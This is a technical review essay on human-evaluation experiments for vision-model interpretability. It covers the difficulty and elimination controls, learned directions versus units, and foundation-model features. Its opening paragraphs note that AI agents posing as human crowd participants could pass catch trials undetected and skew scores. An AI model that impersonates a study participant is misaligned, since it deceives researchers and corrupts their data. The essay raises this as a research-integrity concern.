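AI agents posing as participants would also be hard to detect in an image-choice task. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) found that free-text answers separate agents from people better than timing or ratings do, but an image-choice task collects no free text. An agent that can recognise objects may also pass the catch trials easily. If 10% of the accepted participants were agents that guessed in the real trials, a true score of 80% would appear as 77%. Agents that were good at the task could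 instead raise the score, and the experiment would then partly measure how well one AI system predicts another.

This problem does not affect the 2021 and 2023 results, because browser agents were not widely available even in the summer of 2025. The written descriptions in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* are more vulnerable because a participant could ask a language model to write them, though its forced pointing task is less vulnerable.

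Researchers can no longer repeat the older experiments under the same conditions because Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). The quality of human answers differs so much between platforms that anyone comparing a new model with the nine from 2023 should retest some of the old models alongside it.

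## Does a high score show that a person understands the unit?

Even a precise interpretability score can be a poor measure of understanding. In the standard task, the query images come from the two extremes of a unit's ranking, so a participant can do well without knowing how the unit responds to the images in between. Participants also see nine images that strongly lower the unit's activation, and they may find the answer by ruling out the query image that resembles them. Researchers have tested each possibility by changing only one part of the task.

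### Queries from further down the ranking

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme queries. The reference images still came from the two ends of the ranking. They took the strongly activating query from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and moved the weakly activating query inward from the other end. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so these percentiles correspond to the following positions in the ranking.

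| Difficulty | Percentile of the strong query | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | the extreme end | about 200 at most |
| Medium | 99th | about 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th | about 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th | about 192,000 |

With photographs as references, accuracy fell sharply between the easy and medium tasks and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. With synthetic references, accuracy was already close to chance in the medium task. The team didn't expect synthetic images to help at the harder levels and didn't test them there.

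The photographs change a great deal between the easy and medium tasks, although the paper describes the medium task as only slightly harder, which is true in percentiles. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with at most 1,300 training photographs each, so the top 200 photographs for a unit could all show the same breed of dog. The 12,800 photographs above a medium query must come from at least ten classes. Someone who solved the easy task by matching dogs of the same breed needs a more general idea of the unit to solve the medium one.

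Some decline was also inevitable, because the two queries' activations get closer together as the task gets harder. If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, the easy queries are about 7.2 standard deviations apart, and the queries in the harder tasks are about 4.7, 3.3 and 2.1 apart. A person whose judgments follow the activation equally well over the whole range, but with some error, would drop from 80% in the easy task to about 71%, 65% and 60%. So a falling score doesn't by itself show that people understand only the top of the range.

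### Easy units don't always stay easy

For almost every unit, accuracy was highest in the easy task and lowest in the hard one, as expected. But among units with high scores in the easy task, accuracy fell far more for some than for others. Zimmermann and colleagues found no strong correlation between a unit's score in the easy task and how much that score dropped, and concluded that well-understood units do not necessarily remain well understood when the task gets harder.

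The easy scores can still help predict the harder ones. If the size of the drop is unrelated to the easy score, units with higher easy scores will still tend to do better on the harder test. Sampling error also affects the comparison, because with 30 answers per unit, some of the highest easy scores are partly luck. Those units would probably score lower in any second test.

The team also made a sampling mistake. It meant to use the same 80 units at every difficulty level, but only 63 appeared at all of them. Accuracy still declined rapidly when the team analyzed only those 63, so the mistake doesn't explain the decline.

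### Do moderate activations have other causes?

The harder task may be unfair. If snow causes a unit's highest activations and dogs cause its moderate ones, the references will show snow but the strong query will show a dog. A participant can't be expected to guess that the unit also responds to dogs.

Zimmermann and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reasoned that if a different kind of behaviour produced the highest activations, the distribution of activations would have a small, separate peak at the upper end. They plotted the distributions for 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. They therefore expected the harder queries to reflect the same behaviour as the easy ones.

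This reply isn't sufficient. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, while the harder tasks used two other networks. More importantly, a distribution with a single peak can still have several causes. Suppose 1% of photographs show snow. The unit's activations follow a bell curve centred on 3 for these photographs and on 0 for all the others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The density of all activations is then

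f(x) = 0.99 · φ(x) + 0.01 · φ(x − 3),

where φ is the standard bell curve. This function has only one peak, because the snow photographs are too few to form a second one. Yet the content of the photographs changes completely along the range. Snow appears in more than 99% of photographs at the level of the easy queries, in about 25% at the 99th percentile and in about 2% at the 95th.

A participant who has correctly learned that the unit responds to snow will get nearly every easy trial right. In the medium task, they will recognise the strong query in a quarter of trials and guess in the rest, for a score of about 63%. In the hard task, they will score about 51%, which is close to chance, even though they have learned everything the references could teach.

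### What real units respond to at lower activations

The example with snow and dogs comes from a real unit. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) divided the activation range of units in ResNet-50 into eight equal steps and counted which ImageNet classes appeared in each. One unit responded to snowmobiles, skis and sleds at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down. Another responded to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different levels. These two examples don't show how common either pattern is, but they come from one of the networks in the difficulty experiment.

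La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, looked at more units, using ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. They sorted each unit's activations into five ranges. For each range, a program searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts that best matched the places where the unit was active. They then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their range. One unit's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks. Earlier work that looked only at the highest activations had put the share of such units at 31%.

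The increase from 31% to 85% overstates the change, because a unit with five sets of labels has more chances to include something unrelated. La Rosa and colleagues also call their judgments subjective. They measured activations at individual positions rather than averaging them over the image, so their five ranges don't correspond to the percentiles in the human experiment. Still, their results give reason to doubt that one cause operates across the whole range of activations.

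They also found two patterns that complicate the objection. In some units, lower activations went with a more general version of the same content. One unit responded to streets at several activation levels, and the settings became more specific as the activation rose. A participant who had learned about such a unit from its top images should still be able to answer a harder query. At the lowest activations, however, most units received labels such as "black or blue or grey", which the program also gave to untrained networks. Those activations probably have no specific content to learn.

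The difficulty experiment therefore shows that the most extreme photographs are a poor guide to a unit's moderate activations, but it can't show why. Experimenters could find out by taking the references from the same level as the queries, for example from around the unit's 99th percentile. If accuracy recovered, the moderate activations would have a cause that people can recognise but that the original references didn't show. If accuracy stayed low, there may be no pattern for people to recognise at that level.

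### How much of a unit's work happens at the top?

An explanation that covers only a unit's highest activations might be good enough if those activations accounted for most of its effect on the network's performance. To check this, Oikarinen and Weng set the channels of ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each validation photograph. They added up the sizes of these changes and calculated what share came from the photographs that activated the unit most.

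On average, the top 0.2% of photographs accounted for 1.5% of a unit's total effect, the top 2% for 10%, and the top 10% for 31%. Photographs in the top 0.2% therefore have almost eight times the effect of an average photograph, but there are so few of them that most of the total effect comes from other photographs. The references and strong queries in the easy task come from roughly the top 0.02%.

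The harder queries are therefore closer to the activations that contribute most to the network's decisions, so low scores on them matter for explaining those decisions. Explanations fitted to the whole range of activations don't solve the problem either. Oikarinen and Weng described each unit in a late layer of ResNet-50 as a weighted sum of between four and five concepts on average. Predictions from these descriptions had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real activations, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance. The researchers suspect that many units have no short description.

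People can also help test descriptions over a unit's whole range of activations. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers whether a described concept was present in an image, then estimated how well its presence correlated with the unit's activation across the dataset. Labelling every image would cost about 600 dollars for one description of one unit. The team cut this about 150-fold by showing workers the most informative images and combining their answers with Bayes' rule. However, this method tests a written description and doesn't measure what a person learns from looking at reference images.

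### Finding the answer by elimination

In the corn-detector trial from *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, a participant can choose a query without knowing what the strongly activating references have in common. They can see that one query belongs with the corn in the weakly activating references and pick the other query.

To measure how well people can score by elimination, the researchers kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, at position 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs should give participants almost no information about what activates the unit. If participants needed that information to answer correctly, they would score 50%.

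They did better than that for both models in the control:

- **ResNet-50:** 62 people answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 58.1% to 62.0%.
- **ViT-B/32, a vision transformer:** 46 people answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly, with an interval from 51.3% to 55.9%.

After allowing for guessing, people knew the answer in about 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and 7% for the transformer. The intervals assume that all answers are independent, but each person completed 40 trials, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger, and the evidence for the small transformer effect is weaker than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. This matters little for ResNet-50, where the result is well above chance (50%).

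The control doesn't prove that elimination produced all of these extra correct answers. Photographs that strongly activate a unit might look different from weakly activating ones in ways people notice even without references. In the first laboratory experiment, by Borowski and colleagues, people without references scored close to chance, but that experiment tested InceptionV1. A condition with no references would have shown whether people notice such differences for the two models here.

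The 60% may also underestimate what elimination can achieve. Participants saw mid-ranked photographs in place of the images they were supposed to match, and nobody told them that these photographs were uninformative. Some probably looked for a theme that wasn't there and picked the wrong query because of it.

### Does the ranking of the two models reverse?

According to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, the control changes which of the two models people understand better. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The paper subtracts each model's accuracy in the control from its score:

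ResNet-50: 83 − 60.0 = 23.0 points

ViT-B/32: 80 − 53.6 = 26.4 points

The paper gives the second figure as 27, presumably because it started from an unrounded score. On this measure, the transformer is ahead.

However, subtraction ignores how much room each model had to improve. From a baseline of 60%, a score can rise by at most 40 points, while from 53.6% it can rise by 46.4. Dividing each gain by the room above its baseline gives

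ResNet-50: 23.0 / 40.0 ≈ 57.5%

ViT-B/32: 26.4 / 46.4 ≈ 56.9%

The two models are now practically equal, and the ranking no longer reverses.

The two calculations make different assumptions about the trials that people can solve by elimination. We want to know how often the strongly activating references would have been enough to find the answer. We know how often people succeeded with both sets of references and how often they succeeded without useful strong ones, but we don't know how much the two groups of trials overlap. The table shows the share of trials, corrected for guessing, that people could solve from the strong references under each of three assumptions.

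| Could people also have solved the elimination trials from the strong references? | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 46% | 53% |
| As often as any other trial | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Always | 66% | 60% |

Subtraction corresponds to the first row and division to the second. In the third row, elimination doesn't change the final score because the strong references would have been enough anyway, and ResNet-50 stays ahead. The true case is probably between the extremes, since a trial with clear contrasts is likely to be easy both by elimination and from the strong references. The first row, the only one that supports a reversal, is therefore the least plausible of the three.

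The data are also too noisy to rank the models. If the 2023 averages have a standard error of about 1.6 points, as the pilot experiment suggests, the transformer's 3.4-point lead after subtracting the baselines has a margin of error of about 5 points. ResNet-50's original 3-point lead was also within its margin of error. The scores and baselines also come from different participants, tested about three years apart.

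The paper is right that raw scores are hard to compare if elimination works better for one model than another. The two baselines differ by 6.4 points, well outside their sampling error unless answers from the same person are very strongly correlated. But these data can't show that people understand the transformer's units better.

### Is ruling things out a form of understanding?

Understanding a unit includes knowing which inputs don't activate it strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) requires a good explanation to describe both the inputs that produce a high activation and those that don't. By that standard, a participant who recognises that corn lowers a unit's activation has learned something true about it, so an answer reached by elimination isn't always a flaw in the method.

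A person may learn very little about a unit by ruling out one kind of object. If the unit could respond to any one of 1,000 kinds, ruling out corn leaves 999, but that is enough to answer correctly in a trial where one query shows corn. Learning that a dog unit doesn't respond to wolves would be far more informative, because it shows where the unit's response stops. But wolves are unlikely to be among the photographs that activate a dog unit least, so the easy task hardly ever tests this distinction.

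The importance of a strongly negative activation also depends on how the network uses it. Many networks set negative values to zero before passing them to the next layer. For a unit at such a point, an activation of −10 has the same effect as an activation of −1, so it makes no difference that corn produces the lower value. It can matter in ResNet-50, where some units' outputs are added to other values before this step, and a strongly negative output lowers the sum.

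A choice between two images is a weak test of whether someone's idea of what a unit responds to is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues classify the 2023 task as roughly a measure of AUC, the probability that an explanation ranks a random activating input above a random non-activating one. They tested 18 measures, including AUC, by adding random inputs to those a correct description covered, doubling their number. A reliable measure should give the broader description a lower score, but AUC often barely changed, especially for units that are seldom active.

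A short calculation shows why. Suppose a unit is active for a share f of all images. A participant's idea of it covers all of these, plus an equal number of images that don't activate it. The participant has to guess only when the wrong query happens to be one of the extra images, so the expected accuracy is

1 − ½ · f / (1 − f).

If f is 1%, this is about 99.5%. The participant is wrong about half of the images they think activate the unit, yet they answer almost every trial correctly. Accuracy on the easy task would probably be even higher, because its weak queries come from the bottom of the ranking rather than from all inactive images.

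Oikarinen and colleagues recommend against relying on AUC alone. Their tests used written descriptions, and the 2023 task matches AUC only approximately, but the calculation applies to any choice between an active and an inactive image. A high score in the easy task is therefore good evidence that a participant can tell apart images at the extremes of the unit's activation, but much weaker evidence that they know what the unit detects.

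### What this means for the nine models

The control matters most for small differences between models in the 2023 comparison. All nine models scored about 80% with photographs, but researchers have measured baselines only for ResNet-50 and the transformer, and those baselines differ by more than the two models' scores do. GoogLeNet's slight lead could come from a higher baseline, or higher baselines for other models could be hiding a larger lead. Nobody can tell which without measuring the other baselines.

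Elimination is less likely to have hidden a large benefit of scale. It would have to get harder for people as models get larger, by just enough to cancel out the improvement. The two measured baselines do differ in that direction, since the transformer has more parameters than ResNet-50 and a lower baseline. But even subtraction, the calculation most favourable to the transformer, gives it an advantage too small to distinguish from noise.

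Elimination may also affect the size of the advantage that photographs have over synthetic images. The control used only photographs, and participants may find it harder to rule out a query using weakly activating synthetic images.

Elimination may also explain part of the fall in accuracy on the harder tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues made both queries less extreme, so the weak query resembled the weakly activating references less closely. People may have found it harder to rule out the weak query as well as to recognise the strong one. Changing one query at a time would separate the two effects.

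*Capability ≠ Interpretability* avoids this problem in its main experiments by using tasks that have no second image to rule out. Correcting the older comparison would require measuring the baselines of the other seven models. That would cost roughly $2,800, assuming about 2,500 answers per model at the 2023 cost of 16 cents per usable answer.

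## Are learned directions easier to understand than single units?

People do somewhat better at the forced-choice task with learned directions than with single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, measured an advantage of four to nine percentage points in two convolutional networks. If networks store features in superposition, the earlier comparison of nine models, from 2023, may have tested the wrong components.

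There was little direct evidence before this. For language models, one member of Trenton Bricken's team had scored 162 features by hand and found learned directions much clearer than single neurons. For vision models, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* had used a program to search for clearer directions.

### How a dictionary method separates a unit's meanings

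A unit may respond to both cats and cars. Someone who studies it alone sees a mixture, but the network can still distinguish the two because each also activates a different set of other units. A dictionary method looks for recurring activation patterns across a layer and represents each image's activations as a sum of a few of them.

Colin and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization. Let A be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit. The method looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that contain no negative numbers and make

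‖A − UW‖²

as small as possible. This is the sum of the squared differences between A and the product of U and W. Each row of W is a learned direction and lists how strongly each unit takes part in it. Each row of U lists how much of each direction one image contains. Because nothing can be negative, directions can add up but never cancel out, and many of the amounts tend to end up at or near zero.

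Take three units, a "cat" direction (3, 1, 0) and a "car" direction (3, 0, 2):

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Amount of "cat" | Amount of "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Car | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Cat on a car | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is 1 × (3, 1, 0) + 1 × (3, 0, 2) = (6, 1, 2). Unit 1 has the same activation for all three photographs, so its natural exemplars would mix cats and cars, but the two amounts on the right separate them. The method gets no labels, so a person would supply the words "cat" and "car" after looking at the images with the largest amounts.

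For this table, no other pair of directions reproduces the activations exactly, apart from changes of scale and order. In a real layer the fit is only approximate, and the directions depend on how many the researchers ask for. Superposition also implies more features than units, so a dictionary for a whole layer would need more directions than the layer has units. Sparse autoencoders are usually built this way. They compute the amounts f from an image's activations a with a small network, and training minimises

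‖a − Df‖² + λ · Σ f,

where the columns of D are the directions and the second term penalises using many of them at once.

### Matching directions to units

Colin and colleagues avoided the need for a very large dictionary by working on one unit at a time. They started from 80 units of ResNet-50, based on the sample from the 2023 study. Non-negative factorization can't handle negative activations, so they replaced units in convolution layers with their counterparts in the normalization layer that follows. For each unit they then

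1. took the 300 images that activated it most;
2. learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations for those images;
3. chose the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten;
4. ranked 2,900 images by the chosen direction, to find its reference and query images.

The researchers considered two other ways of choosing a direction. A random choice might pick one that had captured only noise, which would bias the comparison against directions. Choosing the direction with the most influence on the network's output would bias the comparison against units, because nobody had selected the units for their influence.

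The rule for choosing a direction is reasonable but not neutral. If a unit responds to cats, cars and many other things, the chosen direction will probably represent whichever theme is most common in the unit's top images, so participants never have to deal with the other themes. The rule also doesn't require the unit to contribute much to the direction. A high score therefore shows only that people can recognise a main theme among the images a unit responds to, which doesn't mean they understand the unit.

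### Three experiments

The task was close to the one from 2020. Participants had to choose the query that shared visual elements with the strongly activating references. Each person did 40 trials, either all with units or all with directions. The team recruited 481 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of 392 who passed its checks.

| Experiment | Network | Participants | Units | Directions | Test of the difference |
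|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | 133 | 78.8% | 83.5% | z = 3.12, p < 0.001 |
| II, categories matched | ResNet-50 | 130 | 76.2% | 85.1% | z = 4.83, p < 0.001 |
| III, categories matched | VGG16 | 129 | 77.1% | 81.5% | z = 2.46, p = 0.01 |

In Experiment II, people knew the answer in about 52% of trials with units and 70% with directions, after correcting for guessing. The gain was roughly half as large in the other two experiments.

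The paper gives margins of error of 1.4 to 1.6 points for these averages. Treating every answer as independent gives these margins, so they don't account for differences between participants or between units. The directions still scored higher in three separate groups of people, which is better evidence than any one of the margins.

Colin and colleagues also counted their 78.8% for units as a replication of the 83% that Zimmermann and colleagues found for ResNet-50. But the two confidence intervals don't overlap, and the gap of about four points is almost as large as the advantage of directions over units in Experiment I. The platform, the photographs and some of the units had also changed between the studies. Comparing a new score for directions with an old score for units would therefore be unreliable, so Colin and colleagues were right to test both together.

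### Matching the object categories

Participants could answer some trials in Experiment I by elimination, as in the corn-detector trial. In one such trial, the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit is not a monkey detector.

For Experiment II, the team looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 least activating images for ones with the same labels. If there weren't enough, they moved to broader categories in WordNet, a hierarchical database of words, and tried again up to four times. This worked for all but one unit, which they left out of both conditions.

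The advantage of directions over units grew from 4.7 points in the first experiment to 8.9 in the second, because people scored slightly lower on units and slightly higher on directions. If easy category contrasts had caused the advantage, it should have shrunk. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the growth may partly be chance, but the result is evidence against category contrasts as the main explanation.

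But the matching was loose. After several steps up the hierarchy, the same category can include two animals that a participant can still tell apart at a glance. After looking through the trials, the team judged that it had only partly solved the problem. It also didn't measure how often people could answer from the weakly activating references alone. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* later measured this for the units of ResNet-50.

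### Does the advantage grow with depth?

Colin and colleagues conclude that directions help more in deeper layers. With directions, scores rose with depth in both ResNet-50 (r = 0.35, p = 0.001) and VGG16 (r = 0.38, p < 0.001). With units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

As with the CLIP models, these p-values don't show that the correlations for directions and for units differ. If the two correlations are treated as independent, with about 78 units in each, the difference has a p-value of about 0.09 for ResNet-50 and 0.34 for VGG16. Since every direction belongs to a particular unit, a better test would subtract each unit's score from its direction's score and correlate the result with depth. The pattern is only suggestive for now, but it does fit the expectation from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which found more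 polysemantic units in later layers.

### Principal components in AlexNet

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study with a different task, compared the units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with its principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to those before it.

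To show what a component or unit responds to, the team picked evenly spaced values across its range and found the pieces of photographs with the closest activations. This gave a row of images that should change gradually from left to right. The 22 participants saw each row both in order and shuffled, and had to pick the version with a coherent transition. On average they did better with principal components than with single units in every layer, most clearly in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones.

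This task improves on the usual design by covering the whole range of values instead of only the extremes. But it only tests whether people can see an order, and someone can see that images are getting greener without knowing what the direction does in the network.

The design probably also favours components. They are by definition the directions with the most variation, so moving along one changes a large part of the layer's activity. A fully connected layer of AlexNet has 4,096 units, and if one changes while the rest stay at their average values, the closest pieces of photograph may hardly change. Participants would then have no order to see and would fail, even if the unit's most activating photographs all showed the same thing.

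Dey and colleagues also report that 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the first fully connected layer, while 2,782 units are needed to account for the same share. The method chooses components to account for as much variance as possible, so no set of 42 units could have done better, but the size of the gap shows how strongly the units vary together. In most layers, removing the components with the most variance also hurt AlexNet's accuracy more than removing the units with the most variance. This shows that the components matter to the network as a group, but not that the network uses each one as a separate feature.

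### Are directions what the network uses?

People may score better on learned directions because dictionary methods recover the features a network computes with, or only because the top images for a direction look more alike. The scores fit both explanations, and Colin and colleagues themselves describe what they measure as the visual coherence of a set of images.

The images for a learned direction would probably look coherent whether or not the direction is a real feature. Factorization groups images that produce similar activity across a whole layer, whereas a unit's top images only need to activate that unit strongly. Images that produce similar activity across hundreds of units usually look more alike. A useful control would take a unit's 300 top images, group them by visual similarity using another network, and show people the largest group. If people scored about 85% again, the advantage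 of directions would be weak evidence about how ResNet-50 in particular works.

The task is also fairly tolerant of units with several meanings, so the gain isn't a measure of superposition. If a unit responds equally often to m different things, the chance that none of the nine references shows the same thing as the strong query is

(1 − 1/m)⁹.

If a unit's meanings are equally common, the chance that none of nine example images shares a new image's meaning is 0.2% for two meanings, 13% for five and 39% for ten. A participant who sees five cats and four cars can easily match a new cat, so a unit with two clear meanings should be almost as easy to understand as a unit with one. Some of the gain from learned directions may therefore come from removing images that fit no theme.

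Different dictionary methods also find different directions in the same activations. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an early version of their paper, Dey and colleagues built an artificial layer of stripe detectors that differed in three known properties: stripe width, angle, and the order of light and dark. Judging by eye, the team recognised all three properties with independent component analysis, two with principal components and none with non-negative factorization. The test may have been unfair to factorization, which is better suited to things that are present or absent than to a continuous property such as angle. Still, the methods can't all have found the layer's own features, and in a real network nobody knows the correct features to compare the results with.

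Colin and colleagues tested more directly how much the networks rely on directions and units. They set each direction or unit to zero for its 300 most activating images and measured how far the network's output score fell. In ResNet-50, the average difference between a direction and its unit was 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.0018 (p = 0.36). In VGG16, directions had slightly more influence, by 0.002 on average (p = 0.001). The first version of the study, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), stated in its introduction that models rely significantly more on directions. The revised paper concludes that they rely on directions at least as much as on units, which fits these results better.

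Even this conclusion is weak evidence that the network uses the direction as a feature. In the example with cats and cars, setting unit 1 to zero changes the cat photograph's activations from (6, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 0). Setting the "cat" direction to zero removes more, changing them to (0, 0, 0). Removing any large part of a layer's activity is likely to affect the output, whether or not later layers use that part as a single quantity. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* reports the same problem in language models, where learned features often aren't the ones the model uses, and changing them often steers its behaviour less well than expected.

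### What this means for comparing models

People did about equally well with units from ResNet-50 (76.2%) and VGG16 (77.1%), but they did better with directions from ResNet-50 than with those from VGG16 (85.1% to 81.5%, p = 0.016). Colin and colleagues conclude that comparisons based on units alone can be misleading and that earlier results need reinterpreting.

They explain the change by superposition. If ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units, testing single units puts it at a disadvantage. To check this, they measured how close each direction comes to being a single unit, using

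(√n − Σw / √Σw²) / (√n − 1),

where w stands for the direction's weights on the layer's n units. The result is 1 if only one unit has any weight and 0 if all have the same weight. The "cat" direction (3, 1, 0) scores 0.64. The average was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16, so ResNet-50's directions are indeed more spread out.

However, features can be spread across units without superposition. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* distinguishes superposition from composition, in which a network represents something by combining units. If one unit responds to red and another to triangles, a direction for red triangles would give both the same weight and score 0 on this measure, even though each unit has one clear meaning. The published abstract allows for this by calling ResNet-50's representations only "potentially more superposed".

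The difference between the two networks is also uncertain. The p-value of 0.016 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.03. If scores vary between directions as much as they did between units in the 2023 pilot, sampling 80 directions per network gives the 3.6-point difference a margin of error of almost five points. People would clearly do better on the directions tested in ResNet-50 than on those tested in the other network, but another sample of directions might not give the same result.

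*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* raises this concern more generally, for measures of how similar two networks are. Two networks might represent the same features but distribute them differently over their units, and a measure that depends on the units would then understate their similarity. Interpretability scores could be misleading for the same reason. Zimmermann and colleagues' finding about scale still holds for units, but the features of larger models might be clearer once separated.

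The new experiments give no evidence that learned directions are easier to understand than single units. ResNet-50, the network that did better with directions, is more accurate than VGG16 but smaller, with about 26 million parameters to VGG16's 138 million. Repeating the 2023 comparison with directions would also raise a problem already familiar from synthetic images. Ten directions per unit may suit one architecture better than another, so a model could score higher because the dictionary method happened to fit it.

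## Are the features of foundation models easier to understand?

People found the features of four foundation models harder to understand than those of an ordinary image classifier of the same size, according to *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. Julien Colin and three colleagues, who had also worked on the comparison between units and learned directions, released the paper in May 2026 and have since revised it. This time they tested only learned directions, which they call features.

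All six models are vision transformers, and they differ mainly in their training. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models that learned to label photographs. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are all "base" size.

### How the team chose the features

A random sample might pit a texture feature in one model against a dog feature in another. To avoid this, the team looked for features that do the same job in each model:

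1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's last internal representation, using every patch of about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. This gave 7,680 features per model, or 3,840 for ViT-S.
2. They froze the model and trained a simple linear classifier on top of it to predict ImageNet labels.
3. They took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories that cover the 1,000 labels. Every model got the same photographs.
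4. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction.

A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation. If a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the score for "mud turtle", it contributes 1. The team left out features that respond to most images, since these don't stand for anything specific.

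The procedure gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per model. Some features came up for several photographs. This happened most often in CLIP, which had only 545 different features in the sample, compared with 1,305 in ViT-B.

Participants saw three kinds of explanation for each feature: a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that activate the feature strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph that shows where the feature responds. The heatmaps were made with RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of a photograph and records the activation. A part of the photograph gets a high value if the activation tends to be high when that part is visible. Participants saw no weakly activating images and had no second query to rule out.

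### Clicking where a feature appears

In the first task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. The team calls the result localizability. It depends on how the clicked spot ranks in that photograph's heatmap, which is blurred so that a near miss still counts.

Let p be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than that of the clicked pixel, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

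s = 0.5 · p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

A click on a spot with the mean value scores 0.5, the best spot scores 1 and the worst scores about 0. Suppose the mean value lies at the 60th percentile, so m = 0.6. A click at the 90th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.875, and a click at the 30th percentile scores 0.5 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.25.

The team treats 0.5 as the chance level for every feature and model. But someone who clicks at random doesn't score 0.5 on average. A share m of their clicks lands below the mean and earns 0.25 on average, and the rest earns 0.75, which gives

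0.25m + 0.75(1 − m) = 0.75 − 0.5m.

That is 0.45 when m = 0.6 and 0.35 when m = 0.8. The mean is at a high percentile when a few pixels are much brighter than the rest, so random clicks score worst on features that respond in one small place. The formula therefore doesn't unfairly raise the scores of models with many such features. Still, the score doesn't put all models on quite the same scale, although it was anchored for that purpose.

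### Describing a feature in words

In the other task, participants saw the same explanations, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team uses this task to measure what it calls semanticity, which the revised paper splits into two scores, plausibility and agreement.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. The team cut a square of 96 by 96 pixels from each of the nine photographs, centred on the brightest point of its heatmap. A CLIP model then turned the description and the squares into lists of numbers that it had learned to make similar for matching text and images. The score is

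plausibility = average of cos(description, square) over the nine squares,

where cos is the cosine similarity. In practice, the values ran from 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images of a different feature scored 0.19 on average. The first version of the paper had only this score and called it nameability.

When CLIP compares people's descriptions with the squares, specific descriptions score higher than general ones. For one feature, "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.290 with the squares, while both scored 0.312 with whole photographs.

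Agreement measures how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, regardless of whether they are right. If everyone who sees the feather unit's exemplars writes "bird", agreement is high, although they have all missed what the unit responds to. Plausibility can also be high for this wrong description, since the squares would show birds too.

### ViT-B comes out ahead

The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants, including 4,470 written descriptions. The table shows each model's median localizability, median plausibility and average confidence.

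| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models in both tasks (p < 0.001). The plausibility scale is short, so the differences are larger than they look. SigLIP's score is about three quarters as far above the chance level of 0.19 as ViT-S's.

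The paper's claim that every foundation model is less interpretable than the supervised ones is too strong for the click task, where CLIP and DINOv3 score within a point of ViT-S. They clearly trail only ViT-B, but that is the fairer comparison because all three models are the same size.

The team suggests that foundation-style pretraining is the cause and may produce "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. However, the foundation models differ as much from each other as from ViT-B. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from images and text, yet CLIP scored eight points higher than SigLIP in the click task, a larger gap than the six points between CLIP and ViT-B. So something other than the broad type of training must matter a great deal.

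Comparing ViT-S with ViT-B also gives a small test of scale. ViT-B, the larger model, scored almost six points higher for clicks but no higher for descriptions. One pair of models isn't enough to show whether size helps, especially as ViT-B also had twice as many features to choose from.

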